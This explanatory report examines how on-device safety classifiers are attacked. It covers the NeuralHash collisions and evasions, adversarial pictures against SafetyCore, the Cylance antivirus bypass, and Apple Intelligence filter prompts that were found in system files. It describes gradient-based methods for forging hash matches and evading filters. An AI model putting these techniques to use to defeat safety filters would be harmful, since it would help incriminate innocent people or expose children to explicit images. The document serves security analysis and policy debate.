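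Mobile formats unintentionally make gradients unavailable, because their software only runs the model forwards and apps don't need to train it. Zhou and colleagues built REOM, a tool that restored gradient calculations for 92.6% of 244 models from real apps. Existing conversion software worked on only 16 of them. REOM's 18 failures all involved unusual or outdated operations. On the nine classifiers whose accuracy the researchers checked, the converted version's accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of the original's.

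Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a similar tool, TIM, whose developers found that 47% of the 1,250 apps they tested were potentially vulnerable to altered inputs. Makers can disguise a model's operations more thoroughly with a tool called ModelObfuscator, but Huang and colleagues report that later research found weaknesses in that too.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers still generally expected the inventor of a defence to test it against attackers who know how it works and adapt to it. To pass such a test, a defence has to make the classifier itself harder to fool. The best-known method is adversarial training, in which the developer includes altered pictures in the training data. This often makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. Researchers have done little such work on phones. About a third of the attack papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed concern altered inputs,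 but none of the 44 defence papers is about defending against them. Their search covered only on-device models, so it left out the large general literature on adversarial training.

### When secrecy slows an attacker

Keeping the weights secret protects a model most when the attacker can make few queries. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would lengthen the attack on the dog filter from 25 minutes to 150 days, and would slow the attack on perceptual hashes in a similar way. The limit has to cover all of an attacker's accounts together, because someone with 150 accounts could otherwise finish in a day. Some attacks, however, need very few queries. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite GenDroid, which fooled Drebin, a research system for detecting Android malware, 99% of the time with an average of 77 queries. Earlier methods needed more than 1,000.

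The defender also benefits if the classifier reveals little. Real networks are harder to copy from yes-or-no answers than from scores, although this makes almost no difference in the linear example. Rounding the scores helps less, since an attacker can make larger changes to the input until the rounded score changes. The defender is best protected by a check whose result the attacker never learns, such as a silent second check on a server. The attacker then has no measurements and must rely on a surrogate model.

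An operator who sees the queries can also look for signs of an attack, such as thousands of versions of the same picture that differ only by a faint pattern, which honest users rarely submit. The operator can then block the account or quietly stop giving it truthful answers. Attackers can respond by spreading their queries over many accounts or practising on a surrogate model, but both take extra effort.

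Hiding a model's weights does not protect it against attacks that use gradients from a closely related public model. Secrecy therefore works better for a server-side model that the maker trained from scratch on private data. Even then, the maker can't easily tell how different the model is from public ones, because models with different origins can learn to rely on similar features.

An on-device filter loses most of these advantages against the phone's owner, because nobody counts or watches the owner's queries and the app usually has to show whether it has hidden a picture. Without the weights, the owner may still need minutes or hours, rather than seconds, to alter a picture so that it fools the filter, and the change may have to be more visible.

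A stranger who sends pictures to someone else's phone has no access to that phone's filter and may never find out what it did. But if every phone carries the same model, the stranger can buy a phone, test altered pictures on it for as long as necessary, and send only the version that works.

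## Apple's NeuralHash: a secret matching function read from the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check their owners' photos against a list of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before uploading them to iCloud Photos. NeuralHash, the perceptual hash Apple had developed for this, would run on the phones. Within two weeks an outsider had rebuilt it from a copy that Apple had already shipped, and hours later somebody else made two different pictures with the same hash. Apple postponed the system and later dropped it. Because Apple had published much of the design, outsiders could work out which of its protections still held once people had read NeuralHash.

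### The planned system

Apple couldn't compile the list of illegal images itself, because the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally possess them. Child-safety organisations would therefore give Apple hashes instead of pictures. In a document on the system's threat model (the attacks and abuses it had to withstand), Apple (2021) promised to use only hashes that at least two organisations, from countries with different governments, had submitted independently. This would prevent any single government from adding a picture of its choice.

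For each photo on its way to iCloud, the system would work as follows:

1. The phone computes the photo's NeuralHash.
2. The phone compares this hash with an encrypted list stored in its operating system. The encryption prevents the phone from learning the result.
3. The phone packs the hash and a small version of the photo into an encrypted "safety voucher" and uploads it together with the photo.
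4. Apple's servers can open the vouchers of matching photos, but only if the account has reached a threshold of 30 matches.
5. A second perceptual hash on the servers compares the small versions with the known illegal images.
6. An Apple employee looks at the small versions. If they show child sexual abuse, the employee disables the account and reports it to NCMEC.

According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), users could appeal if they thought Apple had made a mistake. A user who turned off iCloud Photos would avoid the check, because the phone would hash nothing.

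The second step uses private set intersection, a way for two parties to find the entries their lists share without revealing the others. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains that Apple's new variant reveals the matches only if there are enough of them.

To enforce the threshold, Apple used secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces that are useless until somebody has enough of them. For a threshold of two, one could hide the number 5 as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Each share is a point on the line, such as (1, 8) or (2, 11). Two points determine the line and reveal the 5, but a single point is compatible with every possible number. A threshold of 30 requires a curve that takes 30 points to determine. Every matching photo gives the servers one more point, and 29 points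 reveal nothing about the secret.

The phones would also upload some dummy vouchers, so that Apple couldn't count the matches in accounts below the threshold. In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, one of several outside reviews that Apple commissioned, Pinkas confirmed that everything would stay encrypted below the threshold, even the vouchers of illegal photos. Bellare, in a paper of the same title, stressed that users must not learn what is on the list.

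### From a photo to 96 bits

In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and described how it works. A neural network with 1.8 million weights, adapted from the MobileNet family, turns a 360-by-360-pixel picture into 128 numbers that describe the picture's visual features. NeuralHash then computes 96 weighted sums of these numbers. Each sum sets one bit of the hash to 1 if it is positive and to 0 otherwise.

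Suppose there were only two features, with values 0.8 and −0.3, and one of the sums gave them weights of 1 and 2. The sum is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the bit is 1. If a slight change to the picture moves the second feature to −0.45, the sum becomes −0.1 and the bit flips to 0. The training is supposed to keep the features nearly constant when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, but a photo has 96 sums, and one of them will often be close to zero. Apple's system counted two pictures as the same only if all 96 bits agreed, so one flipped bit prevented a match.

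### What Apple exposed, encrypted and hid

Apple wanted users to be able to check the system without trusting the company. It planned to put NeuralHash, the matching software and the encrypted list into the operating system, which is identical on every phone, and invite security researchers to inspect the code. For each version of the list, it would also publish a root hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes if any entry changes. Users could compare the root hash shown in their phone's settings with the one on Apple's website.

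A matching root hash proves that a phone has the same list as every other phone, but not that the list contains only illegal images. Apple therefore offered to let auditors confirm, on its premises, that it had built the list only from hashes the organisations had in common. Even these auditors wouldn't see the pictures behind the hashes.

| Part | How Apple protected it | What a leak would allow |
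|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash and its weights | Not at all, researchers could inspect them on the device | Testing altered pictures at home |
| Matching software and threshold | Not at all, Apple would publish the threshold | Little, since they were open anyway |
| Hashes on the list | Encryption, with a key that Apple held | Making harmless pictures that match |
| Match results and vouchers | Encryption, until an account had 30 matches | Users could learn which photos match, or Apple could see photos too early |
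| Second hash | Secrecy, on Apple's servers only | Making pictures that pass both hashes |

The encrypted parts satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, because they would stay secure even if everyone knew their design. Of the parts in the table, only the second hash relied on a secret design. Apple counted NeuralHash itself as open to inspection but had released neither its weights nor a full description, so anyone who wanted to inspect it first had to extract it from the operating system.

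### August 2021

Apple released the threat-model document on 13 August, about a week after the announcement, as MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported. The document gave the threshold of 30 and described the second hash, which Apple's first summary had not mentioned.

On 18 August a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar announced that NeuralHash was already present in iOS 14.3, the iPhone software Apple had released eight months earlier. Ygvar had rebuilt the function in an ordinary programming language and posted the results online. Tsai (2021), in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision*, a running collection of reports and comments, notes that within hours Cory Cornelius had constructed the first collision, two different pictures with the same hash.

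It is harder to make a second preimage, a picture with the same hash as one particular existing picture, but this took little longer. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that anonymous people had made several within 48 hours and published software for making more. By early September a website was displaying a page of kitten pictures that all had the same NeuralHash as a picture of a dog.

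Brad Dwyer looked for accidental collisions in ImageNet, a public research collection, and found two pairs of unrelated pictures with identical hashes. If the hashes were random 96-bit numbers, the chance of finding any such pair, even in a collection of 14 million pictures, would be less than one in 100 trillion. But perceptual hashes are designed to give similar pictures similar codes, and the network sometimes treats unrelated pictures as similar. Apple had expected some accidental matches and set its threshold accordingly.

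Apple replied that Ygvar had analysed a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one. According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*, Apple also said that it had made the algorithm available for researchers to verify, and that a second, private algorithm would check the matches. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. Apple dropped the system before deploying a final version, so nobody could test this directly. But the published attacks needed only the ability to compute the network's gradients, and people could have done that for any successor of the same type.

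Ygvar had also noticed that the same photo can get a slightly different hash on different hardware, because devices round numbers differently and the small discrepancies add up over more than 200 layers. One commentator quoted by Tsai put the difference between an iPad's hash and a Mac's at nine bits. With exact matching, a listed image could therefore match on one device but not on another.

### Thirty matches by accident

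Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. It also tested about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults and found none. The second test is weak evidence on its own, because a true error rate of one in a million would also have produced no matches about 61% of the time.

Apple then assumed a rate of one in a million per photo, much worse than the three in 100 million it had measured. It promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would stay below one in a trillion. If the errors are independent, a library of n photos has on average λ = n/1,000,000 false matches, and the probability of at least 30 is very nearly

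P = e^(−λ) × (λ^30/30! + λ^31/31! + λ^32/32! + …)

where 30! = 30 × 29 × … × 1, or about 2.7 × 10^32. This large number in the denominator keeps P tiny for any ordinary library:

| Photos in the library | Average false matches | Chance of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 4 × 10^−93 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 3 × 10^−63 |
| 1 million | 1 | 1.4 × 10^−33 |
| 5.8 million | 5.8 | About 10^−12, one in a trillion |
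| 10 million | 10 | 2.5 × 10^−7, one in 4 million |

A library would therefore need about 5.8 million photos before the chance reached one in a trillion. At the error rate Apple had measured, it would need about 190 million. For a library of 100,000 photos, a threshold of eight would have been enough. Apple explained that it had assumed every library was larger than the largest real one, which accounts for much of this margin.

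The calculation assumes that false matches are independent from one photo to the next, but people often take bursts of nearly identical shots. Sarah Jamie Lewis, a privacy researcher whom Tsai quotes, pointed out that Apple would remove duplicates, but the shots in a burst are different photos, so one unlucky match could become several. If 30 shots in a burst always matched or failed together, the chance of 30 false matches from that burst would be one in a million, a million times higher than Apple's limit. The second hash and the human reviewer would still check the matches before any report to NCMEC.

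The calculation also doesn't cover pictures designed to match, because the rate of one in a million is for photos taken by people who pay no attention to hashes. An attacker who knows the function and 30 hashes on the list can keep adjusting pictures until they match, so the size of the victim's library and the rarity of accidental matches no longer matter.

### Thirty matches on purpose

Struppek and colleagues measured how often such adjustments succeed. They used 20,580 dog pictures in place of illegal ones and computed their hashes. For each of 10,000 photos from ImageNet, they chose the dog picture with the closest hash. They then used the network's gradients to change the photo's pixels step by step until all 96 bits of the two hashes matched, stopping after 10,000 steps if they still differed.

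They succeeded with 90.81% of the photos, after about 1,190 steps on average. At that rate, an attacker would need to start with about 34 photos to get 30 that match. The altered photos still looked much like the originals, averaging 0.96 on a standard measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical. However, many had patches of odd colour that a careful viewer might notice.

The researchers could choose the nearest of more than 20,000 hashes. Someone who knows only a few hashes on the real list would have a harder task, although the pictures people made in August show that a single chosen hash can be matched. Encrypting the list doesn't stop people who have one of the listed images from computing its hash. But encryption limits the attack mainly to people who already commit a serious crime by having such images, and to governments and organisations that hold them legally.

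### Avoiding a match

Struppek and colleagues also tried the opposite attack, altering a picture so that it no longer matched its original hash. Using gradients, they changed the hash of all 10,000 test photos, typically in about five steps. The altered photos were practically identical to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.9999. Another version of the attack, designed to change as few pixels as possible, succeeded with 98% of the photos and altered 21.5 pixels on average, fewer than one in 5,000.

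An attack counted as a success if it changed a single bit, which is the right test for a system that needs an exact match. Apple could have accepted close matches instead, but the researchers also succeeded every time when they aimed to change more than half the bits, and the average image similarity fell only to 0.96. Jain and colleagues had found the same problem with other perceptual hashes, where looser matching mostly produced false alarms.

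Changing a hash didn't require gradients, either. The researchers edited almost 1.3 million pictures in ordinary ways that any photo app offers, without using the weights to choose the edits. NeuralHash withstood some edits fairly well. Moderate compression, which many messaging apps apply automatically, changed only about 2% of the bits on average, but that is about two bits out of 96, enough to prevent an exact match. Other simple edits changed between a tenth and more than a third of the bits, although people could still easily see what the pictures showed.

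These results suggest that hiding NeuralHash would have done little to prevent evasion. It would have kept attackers from confirming that an edit had worked and from finding changes too small to see. But a person could be reasonably sure of escaping a match without the weights or any technical skill.

### Nearly a straight line

Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NEURALHASH*, asked what an attacker could do with the function's outputs but not its weights. They gradually faded one picture into an unrelated one and computed the hash at each stage. The share of bits that matched the first picture's hash fell almost in a straight line as the blend moved toward the second picture. Ideally, the hash would stay the same while the blend still looked like the first picture, then become unrelated to it.

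An attacker can use this regularity to predict roughly how a change will affect the hash. Bhatia and Meng tested three attacks based on it. The first, which alters a picture to avoid a match, succeeded in all 10,000 trials. The altered pictures had an average similarity of 0.98 to the originals.

In the second, they tried to force a match. They combined pictures from a set of 250 and kept the combinations whose hashes came closest to one of 150 target hashes. None matched exactly, so Apple's system would have ignored them. On average, about 80% of the bits agreed, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

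The comparison with Struppek and colleagues is imperfect, because the two teams used different methods and different amounts of computing. Still, it suggests that the weights mattered much more for forcing a match than for avoiding one. Bhatia and Meng, who worked without the weights, could always avoid a match but never force one, while Struppek and colleagues used the weights to force a match for nine photos in ten. Secrecy would thus have done more to protect innocent people from being incriminated than to protect the system's ability to find illegal images, but Apple couldn't keep the weights secret once NeuralHash was on millions of devices.

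In the third attack, Bhatia and Meng used a picture's hash to guess which of ten kinds of object the picture showed, and did clearly better than chance. Struppek and colleagues had already built a classifier that, given only the hash, picked the right one of 1,000 categories 4.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. One hash reveals little, but thousands from the same person might indicate what kinds of photos they keep. Apple's design, however, encrypted the hashes before they left the phone.

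Bhatia and Meng proposed a simple defence: running the 96-bit hash through SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash. SHA-256 turns identical inputs into identical outputs, so matching pictures still match. But if even one bit differs, the outputs look unrelated, so an attacker can no longer tell whether a picture is getting closer to the target. With this addition, guesses about a picture's content were no more accurate than chance, and near-matches became much harder to produce.

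The defence doesn't stop evasion, as Bhatia and Meng acknowledge, because a picture whose hash has changed still fails to match. It also can't stop an attacker who has the weights and an image from the list, because the attacker can work on the 96 bits before SHA-256 is applied. Two pictures with the same 96 bits will still match afterwards.

### How much the collisions mattered

Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, thought the collisions changed little. In Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, he wrote that the only thing that surprised him was that NeuralHash was already on people's devices. He distinguished evasion from forgery, in which someone makes a harmless picture that matches the list and sends it to an innocent person.

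For a forgery to succeed against Apple's design, an attacker has to learn some of the hashes on the list, make at least 30 matching pictures and get them into the victim's iCloud library. The pictures must then pass the second hash, and an Apple employee must mistake them for images of child sexual abuse. These last two conditions make it harder to get the pictures into the library, because a victim is unlikely to keep pictures that look illegal. Nicholas Weaver, another researcher, concluded that attackers could do no more than annoy Apple's reviewers with useless images until Apple found a way to filter them.

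The second hash was such a filter. Keeping it secret was a better use of secrecy than hiding NeuralHash would have been, because it ran as a silent check on a server and Apple could replace it without updating any phones. Its value depended on whether pictures that fooled NeuralHash would also tend to fool the second hash. Rescorla guessed that the two might have a similar structure and suggested that Apple publish statistics on how often they made the same mistakes, which it could have done without revealing the function. Without those figures, outsiders could not check how well the filter worked, and if it failed, human reviewers would have had to review everything attackers sent.

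Rescorla saw no real countermeasure against evasion. Apple could have tried to hide NeuralHash, but this would have undermined its promise that researchers could check the system. He added that the design was never a serious attempt to stop evasion, since anyone could avoid the check by turning off iCloud Photos. This is a fair description, but it also means the system would mainly have caught people who didn't know about it or didn't bother to avoid it.

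The cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier was much more critical, objecting in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) that Apple "never seemed to consider the adversarial context of the system as a whole". This is too harsh about forgery, because the threat-model document, which Apple had released five days earlier, explicitly discusses pictures altered to cause false matches and gives them as the reason for the second hash. Schneier doubted that the second hash had been part of the original design, since Apple's first specification left it out. His criticism fits evasion better, because none of the document's seven security and privacy requirements concerns illegal images that the system might miss.

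In October 2021, Abelson, Schneier and 12 colleagues published *Bugs in our Pockets*, a paper on client-side scanning in general. They used the collisions as evidence that moving a scanner onto phones helps attackers, who can take it apart and practise on it. They praised Apple for publishing its design and for delaying the launch after the attacks became known. Their main objection was that governments could force Apple to search for other things, which would have applied even if NeuralHash had been perfect.

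Apple's defence against this was the rule about two organisations in different jurisdictions. Abelson and colleagues replied that governments can work together, and asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus jointly submitted a list. If two governments got their organisations to add the same photo of a protest, the photo would pass the comparison of the lists. The second hash wouldn't stop it either if Apple computed that hash from the same organisations' material. The root hash would change, but it also changes with every legitimate update.

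Human review would then be the only safeguard left. Apple argued that its reviewers would see a protest and not child abuse, and that the company would refuse any demand to report it. This is a real obstacle, because a government would have to coerce Apple as well as tamper with the list, but it depends on Apple's conduct and not on cryptography. Abelson and colleagues pointed out that Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to centres run by a state-owned company, and had removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. These cases show that Apple sometimes gives in to governments, though they don't prove that it would have reported protesters.

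Abelson and colleagues also warned that Apple could lower the threshold of 30, or extend the scan to photos that people never upload. Both changes would require a new version of the operating system. Apple had promised to publish the threshold, and researchers could inspect the scanning code, so researchers would have had a good chance of noticing either change. They couldn't have noticed a change in the kinds of pictures on the list, which has to stay hidden because of what it contains. Abelson and colleagues consider this secrecy incompatible with accountability. They think the problem would be worse with a machine-learning classifier, since people might extract illegal training images from a published model.

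### Apple's withdrawal

Apple postponed the system in early September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In August 2023 it explained its reasons in more detail in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group. Apple argued that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new opportunities for data thieves. It also feared that searching for one kind of content would lead to bulk surveillance and to demands to search other encrypted services.

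These reasons are close to the main argument of *Bugs in our Pockets*, and they contradict Apple's position two years earlier, when it presented its safeguards as an answer to this kind of pressure. None of them concerns collisions, but the collisions may still have contributed to the delay, since they quickly made the system look unreliable.

### Scanning proposals since then

The British bill that Abelson and colleagues discussed became the Online Safety Act in 2023. It allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to require services to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. During debate on the bill, the government said that Ofcom could require this only where it was technically feasible. Ofcom could therefore use the Act to require client-side scanning, but the Act itself does not order any company to scan.

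The European Union has moved away from compulsory scanning. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, the European Commission proposed in May 2022 to let authorities order messaging services to scan, including those with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message. Encrypted services would in practice have to check messages on the user's device. The European Parliament excluded encrypted messages from its version in 2023. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a negotiating position without compulsory scanning (Tsai, 2025, *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*).

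Separate interim rules had allowed companies to scan messages voluntarily since 2021. They expired on 3 April 2026, after the Parliament and the member states failed to agree on an extension. According to The Brussels Times' *End of 'Chat Control'?*, the Parliament wanted to exclude encrypted messages and to limit scanning to known material or to users the police had identified. Most member states thought this would make the rules ineffective.

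In July 2026 the member states accepted the exclusion of encrypted messages, and voluntary scanning became legal again until April 2028. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* explains that the exclusion also covers messages that a service will encrypt but hasn't yet. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* likewise concludes that this rules out client-side scanning, which the earlier interim rules had permitted. These rules apply to messages, whereas Apple's system would have checked photos being uploaded to online storage.

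Negotiations on permanent rules continue. In the central dispute, the Council wants to allow companies to scan all their users, while the Parliament wants to require them to scan suspects (Meister, 2026, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*). A sixth round of talks on 29 September ended without agreement on private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). By late November, negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave out end-to-end encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They had not settled whether companies may search unencrypted messages for new abuse images and for attempts to groom children, or whether a judge must approve each search. The next round was due on 8 December.

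## Safety classifiers already on phones and computers, and whom each is meant to stop

Safety classifiers already run on people's phones and computers, though Apple never switched on its photo-matching system. They blur nude pictures, warn about scams, block malicious programs and filter what language models write. There are often easier ways to defeat such a classifier than reading its weights. The value of keeping the weights secret therefore depends on who wants to defeat the classifier and what other methods they can use.

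### Reading a model and tampering with it

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality from integrity. A model is confidential if outsiders can't read it. It has integrity if the device runs the model the maker intended, on genuine input, and acts on the result. Keeping a filter's weights secret doesn't stop the owner of a device from breaking its integrity by replacing the model, skipping it or giving it false input.

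To get past the filter that hides pictures of dogs, for example, the owner could alter the picture of the terrier, change the app so that it never runs the model, or edit the model file. A model of this kind normally adds a constant to its weighted sum. Lowering that constant by 10 takes the terrier's z from 1.4 to −8.6 and its score from 0.80 to about 0.0002. The filter then hides almost nothing, although all 150,528 weights are unchanged.

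Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) tried a similarly small edit on a real model in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*. They collected 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems and devices, and chose one that predicts interactions. On a virtual device without Apple's usual restrictions, they changed 16 bytes of the model's weights. This reversed its answer for seven of eight test inputs, and the eighth was a tie. They saw no check of the weights while the model was running. But the test was tiny, and the model isn't a safety filter. On an ordinary iPhone, a cryptographic seal also protects the system's files, so the owner would first have to get around Apple's restrictions.

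A maker can protect a model's integrity without hiding the model. The maker computes a short fingerprint of the file, signs the fingerprint with a private key and publishes the matching public key. Before running the model, the device recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature. If even one byte of the file has changed, the check fails. This method follows Kerckhoffs's principle because only the private key, which never leaves the maker, has to stay secret.

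Because the device does the checking, an owner who can change its software can remove both the check and the filter, but a stranger who only sends messages to the device can't remove either.

### Owners who want to get around the filter

Some filters, such as age checks, have to work against the person holding the phone. If an app estimates from the camera picture whether its user is an adult, a teenager can get past the check by pointing the camera at an older brother, even if the model judges the brother's age correctly. To prevent this, the app needs some assurance that the face in the picture belongs to the person using it. Keeping the model's weights secret or signing the model file doesn't provide that assurance.

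Apple Intelligence, Apple's collection of language-model features, also has filters that apply to the device's owner, checking both requests and the model's output. Apple hasn't published a full description of them, but outsiders have found parts of the filters.

In August 2024, Willison (2024) reported in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1* that a Reddit user had found what looked like Apple's instructions to its language model in plain files on a test version of macOS. One set seemed to belong to a filter for an image generator. It told a language model to label each request as safe or unsafe and to list which of 12 categories any unsafe request violated. The categories included drugs, hate, self-harm and weapons.

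The files showed that at least part of the filter was a plain-English prompt to a language model. This interested developers, who had wondered how Apple adapted one model to many tasks. It was less useful to anyone trying to get around the filter, because most of the 12 categories are easy to guess. Willison expected people to trick the image filter easily, but he didn't report a test.

Apple had encrypted other filter rules, which somebody decrypted and published in 2025. In a forum discussion among programmers, one user, trebligdivad, noticed that a set of rules about death also contained rules for capitalising Apple's brand names correctly. Another said that the list covered racial terms, politics and politicians, but seemed to lack a well-known online euphemism for suicide. These are casual remarks by anonymous people, but they suggest that the rules protected Apple's image as well as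 its users.

The missing euphemism shows how little a secret word list can do. According to other people in the discussion, internet users adopted it because video sites hid or stopped paying for posts that used the plain word. Those users had worked out what to avoid without seeing any site's list. Publishing a list makes its gaps easier to find, but it also lets the maker's critics point them out.

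An owner who wants offensive text can also use another company's model, so Apple's filters probably do more to prevent accidents and embarrassment than to stop a determined owner. For those purposes, it hardly matters whether a few people have read the rules.

### Children and the people who supervise them

Apple's Communication Safety feature warns children about nude pictures in the Messages app. Apple's August 2021 document discussing attacks on its photo-matching system also describes how this feature would work. A parent could switch it on for a child's account. If a classifier on the child's device labeled a picture sexually explicit, the child would get two warnings before viewing or sending it. Parents of children under 13 could also choose to be notified if the child went ahead. The notification wouldn't include the picture, and Apple wouldn't learn about any of this.

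The child can see the picture by saying yes twice, without having to fool the classifier. Google's feature for its own Messages app works similarly. *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users* explains that a supervised child who tries to send a nude picture gets a warning and can then send it anyway. Keeping the weights secret does not make either feature harder for the child to bypass.

Integrity matters more here, because a parent's choice has little effect if the child can undo it. PhoneArena's *Google Messages is finally rolling out this feature to protect users* reports that the warnings are locked on for supervised accounts and that parents control them through a separate app. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 with unsupervised accounts can turn them off. The warnings are off by default for adults, who can turn them on.

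Apple also considered an abusive partner who makes an adult join a family group with a child's account, so that notifications about the adult go to someone else. The victim would see both warnings, and the second mentions the notification. If they declined to view the picture, no notification would be sent. This protection comes from the design of the warnings, and keeping the model secret wouldn't improve it.

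Strangers have reasons to fool the classifier but no access to the child's settings. Apple discussed a stranger who sends a harmless picture altered so that the classifier labels it explicit. A teenager who ignored the warnings would see a harmless picture. A younger child's parents might be notified, but they could look at the picture on the child's device and see that it was harmless. A forced false positive therefore does little damage, because the result stays within the family, who can check the picture.

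Apple's discussion of altered pictures surprisingly leaves out the opposite error, in which a stranger alters an explicit picture so that the child doesn't get the warning the feature exists to provide. Human checking can't catch this error, because no parent hears about a picture that the classifier missed.

Apple shipped the classifier as part of its signed operating system and promised never to update it separately. Researchers could inspect the code, and nobody could secretly send one family a different classifier. But if somebody found a way to fool the classifier, the fix would be slow, because Apple would have to release a new version of the operating system and families would have to install it.

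### Strangers who send pictures

Google's equivalent of Apple's classifier is SafetyCore, an Android system service introduced in November 2024. Other apps can use SafetyCore to classify pictures, but at the time of the study by Guyomard and colleagues, only Google Messages did. Google has since extended the warnings in Messages to videos.

SafetyCore caused suspicion because it appeared on phones whose owners hadn't asked for it. Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* explains that it classifies content only when an app requests it, and doesn't send the content or the results to Google. The maintainers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, agreed that SafetyCore doesn't do client-side scanning, as The Hacker News' *Android SafetyCore* (2025) reports. Whether they're right depends partly on how client-side scanning is defined, because Google Messages does check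 pictures on the device before the owner sends them. But only the owner sees the result, whereas the scanning proposals that alarmed cryptographers would report it to somebody else.

Guyomard and colleagues found SafetyCore's model, unencrypted, among the files the service had downloaded to a phone. They ran pictures through the model to find out what its output meant. It returned four scores, at least some of which were above 0.5 for explicit pictures and all of which were below 0.5 for harmless ones. The researchers then rebuilt the model in a form that let them compute gradients, which they used to alter three harmless pictures. When they sent these to a phone, Google Messages blurred all three and warned that they might be explicit.

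The altered pictures worked in the real app, which makes the test more convincing than an attack on an extracted file alone.

Three pictures are still very few. An attack that worked 37% of the time would succeed on all three in about 5% of such tests. The researchers also didn't say how many other pictures they had tried. They used one model of phone and one version of SafetyCore. They made the pictures at the small size the classifier takes as input, so the test doesn't show how well alterations would work on full-size photos.

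More importantly, the demonstration covered only forced false positives. Guyomard and colleagues state that the same method can make an explicit picture pass without a blur, but they chose not to show this for ethical reasons. This is plausible, because an attacker can use gradients to lower the classifier's score as well as raise it. But adding something suspicious to a harmless picture may be easier than hiding everything suspicious in an explicit one. Their claim that an attacker could fully bypass the filter on any picture goes well beyond their evidence.

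All three researchers work for Skyld AI, a French company with a commercial interest in model protection. This is a reason to be careful with the conclusion that Google should have protected the model better, though it doesn't make the result wrong. If Google had encrypted the model, the researchers would have had to copy it from the phone's memory, which they describe as feasible.

Guyomard and colleagues also tried to reconstruct typical training pictures from the weights, but the attempt failed quickly. They think the training pictures were too varied and the categories had too much in common. The risk matters because a nude-image classifier's training data may be more sensitive than the model itself, and Abelson and colleagues had worried that a published classifier might reveal illegal pictures. Exposing the weights apparently didn't expose the training pictures straight away, but one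 team's failed attempt doesn't prove that they are safe.

SafetyCore has to stop the person sending a picture. Most people who send unwanted nude pictures on impulse probably won't calculate gradients to get past it. A more patient sender, such as an adult grooming a child, has more reason to make the effort, and might only need a program someone else has written. The phones covered by Guyomard and colleagues' argument all have the same model, so one program could work for many senders until Google replaced the model.

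Replacing the model would help somewhat, since the researchers accept that altered pictures may not work on a new version. Google's help page addresses privacy but doesn't discuss altered pictures. It links to public logs that let outsiders check Google's claims about the SafetyCore package. The logs help with integrity, but they don't stop an attacker who has studied the model, because the attack relies on the phone having a genuine, unmodified copy.

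### Strangers who can buy the product

Malware detectors face attackers with more money and practice. The computer's owner wants the detector to work, and the adversary is whoever writes the malware. That person can buy the same detector and test programs against it before sending them to anyone.

The Australian security firm Skylight Cyber showed how well this can work against an antivirus product from Cylance, which used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. The firm's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the researchers reverse-engineered the product. Cylance had made the code hard to read and encrypted the model. The researchers found the key, but at first they didn't need it because they could have the product's own code score any file they liked, much as DeMistify later did with phone apps.

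The detector computed 7,000 features of each program and combined them into a score from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). It also had a list of exceptions that could overrule the neural network. The researchers suspected that Cylance had added the exceptions in a hurry to correct mistakes. One exception made them think the network itself might be biased towards a certain kind of harmless program.

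They were right, and they could exploit the bias by adding material to a malicious program without changing what it did. This raised the score of one well-known hacking tool from −852 to 999. The same addition got the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019, and close to 90% of a set of 384, past the detector.

The researchers did not need to calculate gradients. They had no special knowledge of machine learning, and one of them told a reporter that the analysis, the attack and the article took about a week altogether, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. They knew where to look because they had read the internals. Someone who could only submit programs and watch the scores might have needed much longer to guess which of the 7,000 features mattered.

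The success rate is disputed. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported rate as about 85%, while Cylance's internal tests found 50%. CERT/CC, the publisher of that account and a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to security flaws, considered the difference unimportant because the attack took little effort either way. Even at 50%, an attacker with four unrelated malicious programs would have about a 94% chance of getting at least one past the detector, if the results were independent.

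Skylight Cyber didn't warn Cylance before publishing on 18 July 2019, because it considered the trick a way around the product, not a software flaw. Cylance had a patch ready on 21 July and installed it automatically. The patch added checks for manipulated features, made the network less sensitive to some overly influential features, and removed the features easiest to manipulate.

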